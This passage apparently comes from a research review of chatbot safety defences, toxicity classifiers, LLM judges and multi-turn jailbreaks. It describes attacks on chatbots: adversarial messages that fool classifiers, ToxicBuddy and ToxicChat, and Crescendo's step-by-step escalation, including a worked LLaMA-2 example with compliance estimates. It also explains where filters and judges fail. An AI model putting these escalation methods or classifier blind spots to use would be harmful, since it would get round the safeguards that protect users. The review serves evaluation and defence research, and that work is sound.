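A safety layer uses a classifier to check the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If the classifier flags either one, the user gets a prepared reply instead. Xu and colleagues wrote two kinds. One is a bland apology saying that the chatbot isn't sure what to say. The other is a non sequitur that asks whether the user would like to talk about something else and suggests a subject chosen at random from a list of 1,087 harmless ones. When a user said that he made fun of old people, the chatbot suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan. The prepared reply becomes part of the conversation history, so the chatbot can continue with the new subject if the user takes it up.

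All of this depends on the classifier. If it misses an insult, the user sees the insult, and if it flags a harmless remark, the chatbot interrupts a normal conversation.

### Training the classifier on attempts to fool it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label as safe, then retrained it on the successful messages and repeated the task with the new version.

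In the first round, workers scored 4.56 out of 5 on average, so the original classifier did little to stop them. The average fell to 2.56 after one retraining and to 1.6 after two, though each round added only 1,000 messages.

The workers also wrote differently when they had a classifier to beat. When Dinan and colleagues asked for offensive messages without one, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity, compared with between 1.2% and 2.6% in the three adversarial rounds. The workers instead used negation, figures of speech and insults that require some knowledge of the world to understand.

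To test whether collecting adversarial messages was worthwhile, Dinan and colleagues trained another classifier on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. They compared the two by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags). On adversarial messages held back for testing, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6 and the other scored 41.8.

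The retraining raised recall on the Wikipedia comments from 81.5% to 86.1% but lowered precision from 85.3% to 71.4%. About 29 of every 100 flagged comments were false alarms, up from 15.

Dinan and colleagues then let the workers attack the best classifier by continuing a conversation, and the average score went back up to 2.89. In one conversation, a speaker says they love to read, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The classifier received only the reply, which is harmless without the remark before it. A new classifier that also received the earlier messages, and could tell them apart from the reply, scored 66.4 on such cases, compared with 59.0 without the earlier messages.

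The workers in this study attacked a classifier, and people wrote all the messages. Xu and colleagues instead had workers attack chatbots, then retrained their own classifier on the resulting adversarial dialogues. It scored 80.8 on a held-out part of that collection, while their next best classifier scored 61.5. They acknowledge that some of this lead comes from training and testing on the same kind of conversation. A version that saw only the latest message still scored 78.3, so learning from real attacks on chatbots mattered more than seeing the context.

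### Safety under attack, and engagingness in ordinary chat

For the safety test, three people judged each chatbot's replies in the 180 adversarial conversations. For engagingness, raters read two ordinary conversations, one with plain BlenderBot and one with a modified version, and said which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. A score of 50% means no preference. The last column gives the share of replies that changed the subject in ordinary conversations.

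| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies under attack | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | – | – |
| Layer with a classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| Layer with a new classifier, no adversarial dialogues | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Layer with the adversarial-dialogue classifier | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
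| Layer that avoids sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Adversarial-dialogue and topic layers together | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Safety "baked in" by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Safety "baked in" from the start of training | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |

With the adversarial-dialogue classifier, 170 out of 180 replies were acceptable. The underlying chatbot was still plain BlenderBot, so the improvement of 39 percentage points must have come from replacing its replies. This means the classifier layer changed the subject in at least roughly two out of five of these conversations. Changing the subject is a sensible response to someone goading a chatbot, but it would be less welcome to someone who brings up racism or a violent partner in good faith. The study did not test good-faith conversations of this kind.

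Only the topic layer on its own made BlenderBot significantly less engaging. Xu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging, but the preference votes only weakly support this. In the ordinary conversations raters read, the adversarial-dialogue layer replaced just 0.3% of the replies, so the raters were in effect comparing BlenderBot with itself. That low replacement rate is better evidence than the vote that the layer does little harm to polite conversation.

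The votes also seem noisy. The topic layer scored 37% alone and 50% when Xu and colleagues added a safety classifier, even though it changed the subject just as often. They say they are unsure why the score rose.

The topic layer catches different content than the safety classifiers do. It detects politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, and a safety classifier flagged fewer than one in ten messages from conversations on these subjects. However, the combined layer outperformed the adversarial-dialogue layer alone by only four replies out of 180.

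Some of the replies that got through contain nothing a classifier would obviously flag. When a user asked BlenderBot whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it answered that this was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could. The layer passed this reply and the one about hating life in the United States.

Blocking offensive words achieved much less, because BlenderBot still generated offensive replies using words that weren't blocked. When Xu and colleagues stopped it from generating any word or phrase on a blocklist, the share of its replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another.

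### Why clean training data was not enough

If removing offensive text before training stopped the chatbot from producing offensive replies, the layer would be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues tested this on models of 400 million parameters, since training the larger one repeatedly was too expensive. Dropping every example with a flagged message or reply removed 30% of the training data and cut the share of flagged replies by nearly two thirds. Dropping every author who had triggered the classifier in more than 12% of their posts removed 70% of the data but still left 11.1% of replies flagged, about twice the share left by the first method. Much of the offensive text evidently came from people who are usually civil.

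After fine-tuning on polite conversation, the two methods gave nearly the same result, at 6.8% for removing examples and 6.4% for removing authors. Neither noticeably worsened the automatic measures of conversational quality.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that a chatbot trained on clean data is vulnerable. Its training data contains no insults, so it hasn't learned how to respond to one, and it may repeat the insult because these models often copy their input. The cleaning method makes this worse because it removes an example when either side of the exchange is offensive, including those in which someone answered a hostile message calmly. Cleaning only the fine-tuning data leaves a different problem, since the chatbot can still retain what it learned from Reddit during pre-training.

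The argument is plausible, but Xu and colleagues did not test its central claim directly, because they left the models trained on cleaned data out of the human-judged adversarial test. The closest evidence comes from DialoGPT, which Microsoft trained on filtered data. The judges accepted only 52.8% of its replies under attack when it had no minimum reply length.

Xu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a 400-million-parameter model to write in a style chosen by the operator. In the "calm" style, a classifier flagged 3.8% of its replies to Reddit conversations, compared with 16.1% when the operator chose no style. But a model writing in a calm style can still go along with what an attacker suggests, and under attack the advantage disappeared, with 60.0% of replies acceptable in the calm style and 62.2% without a style.

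### Training the change of subject into the chatbot

"Baked-in" safety keeps the offensive training examples that cleaning would remove, but changes the replies. Where a classifier flags the last message or the reply, Xu and colleagues replace the reply with a change of subject, such as an invitation to talk about paddleboarding, and train the chatbot on the altered example. The chatbot needs no classifier after training, which saves computing power. This also matters for models that anyone can download, because users can switch off a separate safety layer.

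Fine-tuning BlenderBot in this way raised the share of acceptable replies under attack from 55.0% to 75.6%. Using the same classifier as a layer instead brought the share to 87.2%. Xu and colleagues also tried replacing replies with the bland apology, but raters liked that version significantly less than plain BlenderBot (40% against 60%).

The engagingness scores don't capture the main drawback of baked-in safety. Xu and colleagues varied how often the altered examples appeared in training and measured the effect on Reddit conversations.

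| Weight of altered examples in fine-tuning | Replies flagged by a classifier | Replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

The human tests used the last setting, which almost eliminates flagged replies but makes the chatbot change the subject in two out of three Reddit conversations. The classifier flagged only 16.5% of the replies people had written, so many of these changes of subject were probably unnecessary. In polite chat between crowdworkers, the same chatbot changed the subject 0.2% of the time, so the raters had no reason to complain.

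The version with safety built in from the start of training was even more extreme. It changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit conversations, but the judges found nearly a third of its replies to the adversarial conversations unacceptable. These results are hard to explain if it had learned to recognise offensiveness. It may have learned to recognise text from Reddit instead, because all the altered examples in its pre-training came from Reddit and the attackers' messages read more like ordinary chat.

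### Learning to take criticism

All these defences try to stop an offensive reply before the user sees it. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) covers what happens when the user objects to one. In one example, BlenderBot is told that it is scaring somebody by praising the taste of Labrador meat, and it answers that Labradors are the most popular breed of dog.

Ung and colleagues took excerpts from the adversarial dialogues that ended in an offensive message. One group of crowdworkers wrote an objection to each, and another group wrote a polite reply that accepted the objection. This produced 7,881 short dialogues. The researchers fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and the medium DialoGPT on them, mixed with equal amounts of ordinary conversation.

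Before this training, BlenderBot apologised in 19.2% of its replies to objections. Afterwards, both chatbots apologised in about 90%. When raters chose which reply was more likely to lead to a civil conversation, they picked the retrained BlenderBot over the plain one 83% of the time and over BlenderBot with a safety layer 81% of the time. The version with the safety layer was the most likely of the chatbots to ignore the objection, because the layer responds to a complaint about an insult by proposing a new topic.

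The retraining helped only in this situation. In ordinary conversation, a classifier rated 97.9% of the retrained BlenderBot's replies safe, compared with 98.1% before. Ung and colleagues say they were not trying to make the chatbot less likely to offend. They report it remained as engaging as before.

The training data had to be mixed carefully, because a chatbot can easily learn to apologise too often. Ordinary conversations in the training set normally begin with short character descriptions, and the adversarial ones don't. In a trial that kept the descriptions, the chatbot apparently learned to apologise when they were missing. It used the word "sorry" in 25% of its replies in general conversation, and only 40% of those apologies were appropriate.

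### The defences against ToxicBuddy

The tests so far used hostile or probing messages from people, but Si and colleagues tried three defences against ToxicBuddy's queries, which are mostly non-toxic. The table gives the non-toxic-to-toxic rate for the plain version of the attack and for its two refinements.

| Victim and defence | Plain | Selected clusters | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
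| BlenderBot, medium, no defence | 3.27% | 4.03% | 3.97% |
| BlenderBot, medium, safety filter | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.50% |
| BlenderBot, large, no defence | 6.67% | 10.57% | 9.90% |
| BlenderBot, large, safety filter | 0.80% | 1.07% | 1.23% |
| BlenderBot, large, SaFeRDialogues | 2.77% | 3.97% | 5.73% |
| DialoGPT, no defence | 8.27% | 10.43% | 10.70% |
| DialoGPT, safety filter | 2.93% | 2.90% | 3.83% |

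The filter, a safety classifier from ParlAI, removed about nine tenths of the successes on the two BlenderBots and about two thirds on DialoGPT. Training on SaFeRDialogues removed between 42% and 62%, more than one might expect, since these queries stand alone and contain no complaint to apologise for. The retrained BlenderBot may have become more conciliatory in general or answered some of the questions with an apology, but Si and colleagues don't say which.

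The third defence was distillation. Si and colleagues count the medium BlenderBot as a defended version of the large one because it is distilled, and its rates are less than half as high. But the medium model is also about seven times smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. That would have required a model of the same size trained in the usual way.

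Chen and colleagues found that the medium BlenderBot also resisted their five-turn attack better than the large one. The 90-million-parameter BlenderBot did far worse than either, which they present as a case of distillation making a model more vulnerable. But Roller and colleagues trained that model as one of their original sizes, so the result probably isn't evidence about distillation.

### What the filter left behind

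Si and colleagues use the Perspective API to count successes, but the filter uses a different classifier. Any success that remains after filtering is therefore a reply that Perspective flags and the filter passes.

On both BlenderBots, the filter lowered plain ToxicBuddy's success rate by almost exactly the share of replies that ParlAI's safety classifier had flagged when Si and colleagues used it as a second judge. For the large model, the classifier had flagged 5.80% of replies, and the success rate fell by 5.87 percentage points. For the medium model, both figures were 2.90. Subtracting one classifier's count from the other's would have predicted most of this "defence" result in advance. We can't tell from it whether a person would find the remaining replies offensive, or how many offensive replies both classifiers missed.

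DialoGPT doesn't follow the pattern. The classifier flagged 3.70% of its replies, but the filter lowered the success rate by 5.34 points. The filter may have been a different version of the classifier, or it may also have blocked some queries.

Chen and colleagues also applied ParlAI's filter to their attack. The table gives the toxic sentence generation rate (the share of conversations with at least one toxic reply) for the steadily escalating version of the attack and as an average over all four versions.

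| Victim | Escalating attack, no filter | Escalating attack, filter | All four versions, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 60% | 10% | 5.1% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 33% | 2% | 2.3% |
| DialoGPT, large | 41% | 9% | 2.5% |

The introduction to their paper describes the averages as non-toxic-to-toxic rates, but the results section describes them as toxic sentence generation rates. The average for DialoGPT must also be slightly too low. Two of the four versions still had rates of 9% and 2%, so the average would be at least 2.75% even if the other two had rates of 0%.

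Chen and colleagues let each conversation run without a filter and discarded the flagged replies afterwards. A live filter would have replaced the first toxic reply, changing the attacker's next message and the victim's answer to it. It might therefore do better than these figures suggest by interrupting the escalation, though an attacker could also use the replacement's new subject to start again.

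Both studies say that filtering makes the chatbot less useful, because a user who asked a harmless question gets no proper answer. Si and colleagues call the loss significant, but neither study measures it. The blocked answer is often an insult, so the user loses something useful only when the filter blocks a harmless reply. The best evidence on that loss is still the share of needless topic changes that Xu and colleagues counted in ordinary chat.

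### Choosing a filter for the public

Xu and colleagues ask whether a failure rate of 3.4% under attack is low enough to release a chatbot, and leave the question open. The answer depends partly on how many users attack the chatbot. If it sends 100,000 replies and 1,000 of them answer messages as provocative as those in the adversarial test, the 3.4% rate would apply to those 1,000 and not to the 99,000 replies in ordinary conversation.

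| Defence | Unacceptable replies to provocative messages | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 0 |
| Adversarial-dialogue layer | 56 | about 300 |
| Adversarial-dialogue and topic layers | 34 | about 4,750 |

On these assumptions, the first layer is easy to justify. The topic layer prevents another 22 bad replies but adds nearly 4,500 interruptions, most of them presumably in harmless talk about politics, religion or health. An operator with mostly hostile users would prevent more bad replies per interruption. A chatbot for patients could hardly use the topic layer.

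The annotators who judged which replies were "unacceptable" were also a narrow group of English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues kept only test examples on which several of them agreed. They warn that this procedure may overlook remarks that mainly offend a minority. Ung and colleagues hope that chatbots could eventually learn each user's limits from that user's objections, which is one reason they wanted chatbots to respond well to objections. Tay went wrong by learning from users, so a chatbot that learned this way would need protection against people who object in bad faith.

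## Can the same classifiers guide an attack and judge its success?

Xu and colleagues had people judge the replies to their adversarial messages. Most other success rates for attacks on chatbots come from a handful of classifiers, and researchers often used the same classifier to build the attack and to count its successes.

| Study | Choosing queries or training the attack | Judging the replies | Running the defence |
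|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Crowdworkers | People, plus a safety classifier for ordinary conversations | Their own safety classifiers |
| Mehrabi and colleagues (UTSC) | Average of Perspective API, Toxic-bert and ParlAI's safety classifier | Each of the three separately, plus people for UTSC-1 | Toxic-bert |
| Si and colleagues | Perspective API | Perspective API, with ParlAI's classifier as a second count | ParlAI's classifier |
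| Chen and colleagues | Comments that people had rated for toxicity | Perspective API | ParlAI's classifier |
| Perez and colleagues | A classifier trained on the adversarial dialogues of Xu and colleagues | The same classifier | – |
| Lee and colleagues | One classifier that scores query and reply together | The same classifier | – |

If an attacker trains a query generator on a classifier's labels, the classifier's errors can inflate the success rate measured with that same classifier. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 queries, of which 20 draw insults and another 20 draw harmless replies that the classifier flags because they name a religious minority. The attacker then trains a generator on all 40 queries. If 5% of the new queries draw insults and 15% draw harmless replies flagged for the same reason, the measured success rate rises from 4% to 20%, while the true rate rises from 2% to 5%.

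### Choosing with one classifier and scoring with another

Mehrabi and colleagues checked for this problem by choosing the attacker's query with only one classifier and scoring the replies with the other two. UTSC-1, which sends the most toxic candidate, still worked. The table gives average Perspective scores for the four versions of the attack.

| Classifier that chose the query | Score of query | Score of reply |
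|---|---|---|
| All three, averaged | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Toxic-bert | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Perspective API | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| ParlAI's safety classifier | 0.53 | 0.20 |

If the attack depended on errors peculiar to Perspective, the queries selected with Perspective should have drawn replies with much higher Perspective scores than the other queries did, but the difference is at most 0.02.

This is reassuring, but UTSC is not the attack most likely to exploit such errors. Its classifiers score only the attacker's candidate messages, so the attacker gets no feedback on replies. An error could still carry over if the classifier overrates the toxicity of a word in the message and the chatbot repeats that word. ToxicBuddy and the reinforcement learning method of Perez and colleagues learn from scored replies, so a transfer test would be more informative for them.

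Transfer also can't reveal an error that the classifiers share. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless reply only 0.25% of the time. If their errors are identical, the figure is 5%, and the second classifier adds nothing. Toxic-bert is part of Detoxify, an open-source collection. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Detoxify's training data come from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) describes the two tools as trained on the same dataset. Transfer from Toxic-bert to Perspective is therefore a rather weak test of an attack.

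ParlAI's classifier is a better second judge because its training included attacks on chatbots. But its predecessor was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and Perspective grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, so some overlap in training data is likely here too.

The human ratings are stronger evidence than any of these transfers. Crowdworkers judged about 20% of the replies to UTSC-1 toxic, close to Perspective's figure, so the attack clearly drew some replies that people object to. But the similar totals don't show how often Perspective was right about a particular reply, because two judges can each flag 20 replies out of 100 without flagging the same ones.

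### Agreement when most sentences are harmless

Si and colleagues tested Perspective on individual sentences. Three of the paper's authors independently labelled 950 queries and replies as toxic or non-toxic. The sample covered all five chatbots in the study, with queries from 4chan, Reddit and ToxicBuddy. The three agreed with each other fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.63), and the paper reports 92.9% agreement with Perspective. But by their majority vote, nearly half of the sentences Perspective flagged were non-toxic (precision of 0.53), and it missed more than a third of the toxic ones (recall of 0.64).

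Both results can hold because most of the sentences were harmless. Let $\pi$ be the share of toxic sentences, $P$ the precision, $R$ the recall and $A$ the agreement. The missed sentences make up $(1-R)\pi$ of the total and the false alarms $R\pi(1-P)/P$. Together they account for all the disagreement, so

$$\pi\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right] = 1-A.$$

The published values give a $\pi$ of about 0.077, or 73 toxic sentences out of 950. The paper doesn't report the counts, but they must have been close to these if the 92.9% compares Perspective's labels with the majority vote.

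| | Toxic according to the authors | Harmless according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Perspective | 47 | 41 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 836 |

These counts also give a correlation of 0.55, close to the 0.54 that Si and colleagues report. A classifier that never flagged anything would have matched the authors' labels on 877 sentences, or 92.3%. The reported 92.9% agreement is barely higher, so precision and recall are much more useful measures.

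Si and colleagues also give these figures for the other two classifiers. The last column is calculated from them.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Sentences flagged out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.53 | 0.64 | about 88 |
| Toxic-bert | 0.43 | 0.65 | about 110 |
| ParlAI's safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.27 | about 25 |

The paper's text gives the safety classifier's recall as 0.21, but only 0.27 fits its published F1 score.

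In this sample, Toxic-bert is the most sensitive classifier and ParlAI's the least. Mehrabi and colleagues found the opposite order. Different versions, cutoffs or kinds of text could each explain the reversal, so a sensitivity ranking from one study may not hold in another. Perspective has the best F1 score of the three in the labelled sample, and Mehrabi and colleagues found it closest to human judgement, though they give no precision or recall.

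Si and colleagues also report that Perspective made the same decision as Toxic-bert 96% of the time and as ParlAI's classifier 79% of the time. The 79% figure can't come from the same 950 sentences. If Perspective flagged about 88 of them and ParlAI's classifier about 25, the two could disagree on at most 113, so they would agree at least 88% of the time.

### Correcting a success rate

Precision and recall can turn a count of flagged replies into an estimate of toxic ones. ToxicBuddy's highest rate on DialoGPT was 10.70%, or 321 of 3,000 queries. With a precision of 0.53, about 170 of those replies are really toxic. With a recall of 0.64, these 170 are only 64% of all the toxic replies, so the total is about 266:

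$$10.70\% \times \frac{0.53}{0.64} \approx 8.9\%.$$

The corrected rate is close to the original because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel. Individual labels are much less reliable than the total, since about 150 of the 321 "successes" would be harmless, which matters to anyone who trains an attack or a defence on them. The correction is also imprecise because the labelled sample contains few toxic sentences. This uncertainty alone means the true rate could be between about 7% and 11%.

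A bigger uncertainty is whether the error rates apply to DialoGPT. Only about 50 of the labelled sentences were its replies, and Perspective would have flagged perhaps five of them. Precision also depends on how common toxicity is. If we hold constant the share of harmless sentences that Perspective wrongly flags (41 out of 877, or 4.7%) instead of precision, the corrected rate is about 10%. But that share varies too, since Perspective flagged none of DialoGPT's replies to polite chat. Perspective can also miss the hostility in a query, and a toxic reply to that query then counts as a non-toxic-to-toxic success.

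On the same 3,000 replies, ParlAI's safety classifier flagged only 3.27%. Correcting this figure in the same way gives $3.27\% \times 0.78/0.27 \approx 9.4\%$, close to the 8.9% from Perspective. Some of this closeness is luck, since the corrected figures for the plain version of ToxicBuddy are 6.8% with Perspective and 10.7% with the safety classifier. The two classifiers' figures also count slightly different things, because the safety classifier's figure includes replies to toxic queries. Still, the corrected figures suggest that DialoGPT's true rate is nearer 10% than 3%. They don't show whether the fixed openings made the attack better or worse, because the openings raised the rate under Perspective but lowered it under the safety classifier.

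A more direct check would be to label the flagged replies and a random sample of the others. At the rates above, about 96 of the 2,679 replies that Perspective did not flag would be toxic, so a sample of 300 should contain about 11. Labelling only the flagged replies would measure precision but not how many toxic replies Perspective missed.

### Which replies the classifiers get wrong

Some of these errors depend on who is speaking or which group a text mentions, so they do more than add random noise to a success rate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Sap and colleagues (2019) found that widely used hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity, and that models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson,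 Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) directly tested Perspective, Detoxify and several sentiment tools on text from YouTube and Twitter and on spoken interviews. Most of the tools were still biased against expressions from the dialect. One explanation is that some of these expressions occur mostly in toxic examples in the training data.

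Naming a group can have the same effect. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. A chatbot that answers a question about a minority will usually name that minority, so its reply may score as more toxic than an equally polite reply about films.

Classifiers tend to miss prejudice expressed without abusive words. Si and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot says it doesn't know a single successful Black person. Human annotators marked the reply as toxic, but Perspective did not. Perspective flagged another reply, which told the user that something made them look silly, though the annotators thought it harmless. A generator trained on Perspective's labels would learn to provoke replies like the second rather than the first.

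Missing context causes other errors. The studies of triggers gave Perspective one message at a time, so it would miss a bare "I agree" after a slur. This would make BlenderBot look safer than it is, since it agreed with offensive comments more often than DialoGPT did in Baheti and colleagues' comparison. Perspective can also make the opposite error. Hartmann and colleagues note that it has labelled counterspeech as hateful, so a chatbot that quotes an insult to reject it could score worse than one that simply endorses it.

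Even a correct label can mislead if readers take "toxic" to mean hateful. When a user asked the large BlenderBot why Donald Trump does something, it called him a narcissistic sociopath. The medium BlenderBot called Hillary Clinton a terrible person. ToxicBuddy counts both replies as successes, just as it does when DialoGPT tells a user not to belong to a religious minority, because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. Perspective also scores identity attacks, insults and threats separately, and reporting those scores would have distinguished these cases at least roughly.

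A higher score doesn't mean a worse remark either. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that were half toxic and half harmless. Suppose that on such data a score of $s$ meant exactly a probability $s$ of being toxic. In text where a share $\pi$ is toxic, the probability would be

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid s)=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.077$, as in the labelled sample, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 7.7%, a score of 0.8 to 25% and a score of 0.95 to 61%. Real scores won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows why a cutoff of 0.5 can produce many false alarms in conversation that is mostly harmless. It also shows why average scores, which several of the trigger studies report, are a poor measure of how severe the replies were.

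### Scores that change, and a service that is closing

Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective without letting researchers choose an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of unfinished sentences, in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 in the original scoring, done before September 2020, to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% drop, but the drop between these counts is 46%.

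Some of the change was clearly an improvement. The score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and many of the other large drops were for prompts with foreign names or technical terms. Prompts containing words such as "black" and "white" also often changed from toxic to non-toxic. In the other direction, 232 prompts became toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained profanity that the older version had missed.

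Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of 37 language models in HELM, a continuously updated comparison of models that was then only about six months old. The share of text scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. For a recent method of making text generators less toxic, the average worst score among 25 continuations fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop.

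For chatbots, this affects comparisons between studies more than comparisons within one. Chen and colleagues published Perspective rates for five-turn conversations a year after Si and colleagues published them for single queries. If Perspective had become more lenient in between, the later attack would look weaker than it was. Rescoring both sets of replies on the same day would remove this doubt. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend doing so whenever the text is available, and publishing the replies with their scores and the date of scoring.

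Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another tool, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective after the shutdown. But researchers can't use the archive to score new replies from DialoGPT. Toxic-bert and ParlAI's safety classifier are open models, so anyone who keeps a copy can continue using the same version, which will make the same errors.

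### Language models as judges

Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge, which reads a reply, usually together with the query, and applies a written definition of harm. This could fix two of Perspective's weaknesses, since the judge can recognise agreement with a slur and researchers can tell it to count hate speech but not insults to politicians. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the result then depends on the wording of the instructions, which researchers don't always publish.

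Some evidence suggests that such judges work for toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* cites a multilingual test in which GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of English text closely matched human ratings. The paper also compared several smaller models with human ratings, then used a cheap one, Gemma3-4B, to score posts about immigration to the United States.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 300 replies from safety-trained assistants. People marked 136 replies as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, which the paper calls closely consistent. This validation is weaker than it looks because the paper publishes only the totals, so GPT-4o and people could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 replies.

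*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels reply by reply. The study attacked four open models with harmful requests and had people rate 6,642 of the replies for how fully they complied. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

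The sample was unusually hard, though. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged, and they found just 22% of these harmful (the paper swaps the two percentages). The sample included few plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. The 950 sentences that Si and colleagues labelled have the opposite bias, because so many were easy. A judge's accuracy on either sample would be a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary replies. Judging whether a reply complies with a harmful request is also a different task from judging whether it insults someone.

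The study's findings about repeated attempts apply more directly to chatbots. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at a request and succeeds if the judge flags any reply. If the judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. In the study's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. One version of ROTATION tries each message up to 18 times. By the same arithmetic, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would report a success in 60% of such attacks on a chatbot that never said anything toxic. Some of the 94% that Ren and colleagues report may be such false successes.

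Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on assistants, the success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30% on two of the models tested. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at identifying explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice on subjects like finance. If toxicity follows the same pattern, a language model judge should recognise DialoGPT's open insults fairly well and have more trouble with polite replies that go along with a user's prejudice.

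## How do these attacks relate to multi-turn jailbreaks of later assistants?

ToxicChat, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses a five-turn conversation to try to draw a toxic reply out of a chatbot. A multi-turn jailbreak also spreads an attack over several messages, but it targets an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude and aims to make it carry out a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described an early example, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Crescendo begins with a harmless question on a related subject and moves toward the forbidden question in small steps, building on the assistant's answers. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 multi-turn methods in *SoK*, a review of the field.

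| | ToxicChat | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's training | Imitate human conversation | Follow instructions but refuse harmful ones |
| Success | A reply that scores above 0.5 for toxicity | A reply that carries out the forbidden task |
| Attacker's aim | Make the chatbot itself offensive | Get material to use, such as instructions or propaganda |
| Escalation | Messages become more toxic | Messages stay innocuous while the replies approach the task |
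| Judge | Perspective API | GPT-4, with a second GPT-4 check and some human review |

### An insult and a usable answer

Russinovich and colleagues also scored Crescendo's results with the Perspective API, so we can apply both definitions of success to the same attack. For each of 15 tasks, they published the highest score that GPT-4's replies reached on any of six attributes, including insult, profanity and threat. Only a sexually explicit story and a rant full of swearing scored above 0.5. Instructions for making a weapon reached 0.15. A white nationalist manifesto reached 0.36, although the GPT-4 judge gave it 100 out of 100. The researchers left out Perspective's identity-attack score because they considered it irrelevant to their tasks, which is odd given the manifesto. Even allowing for that omission, the measure used to count ToxicChat's successes would have missed most of Crescendo's.

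The attacker's aim also affects which success rate matters. Someone who wants instructions needs only one good answer and can ignore the refusals, so success within ten attempts is a sensible measure. An operator worried about insults needs to know how often ordinary users will see them.

### Escalation against a model that refuses

Chen and colleagues sent some queries to chatbots both alone and in conversation, but how they selected those queries makes it hard to isolate the effect of the earlier turns. Russinovich and colleagues tested that effect with a short example on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Meta's assistant. The attacker asks for a history of English swearing, then for a history of one swear word, and finally for a paragraph using "it", meaning that word. LLaMA-2 usually begins a refusal with "I" and an acceptance with "Sure", so Russinovich and colleagues used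 the probabilities of these openings to estimate how often it would comply.

| Message | Earlier messages | Estimated compliance |
|---|---|---|
| History of the word | None | 36.2% |
| History of the word | History of swearing | 99.99% |
| Paragraph using "it" | History of the word | 17.3% |
| Paragraph using "it" | Both histories | 99.9% |
| Paragraph, with the word identified again | Both histories | Under 1% |

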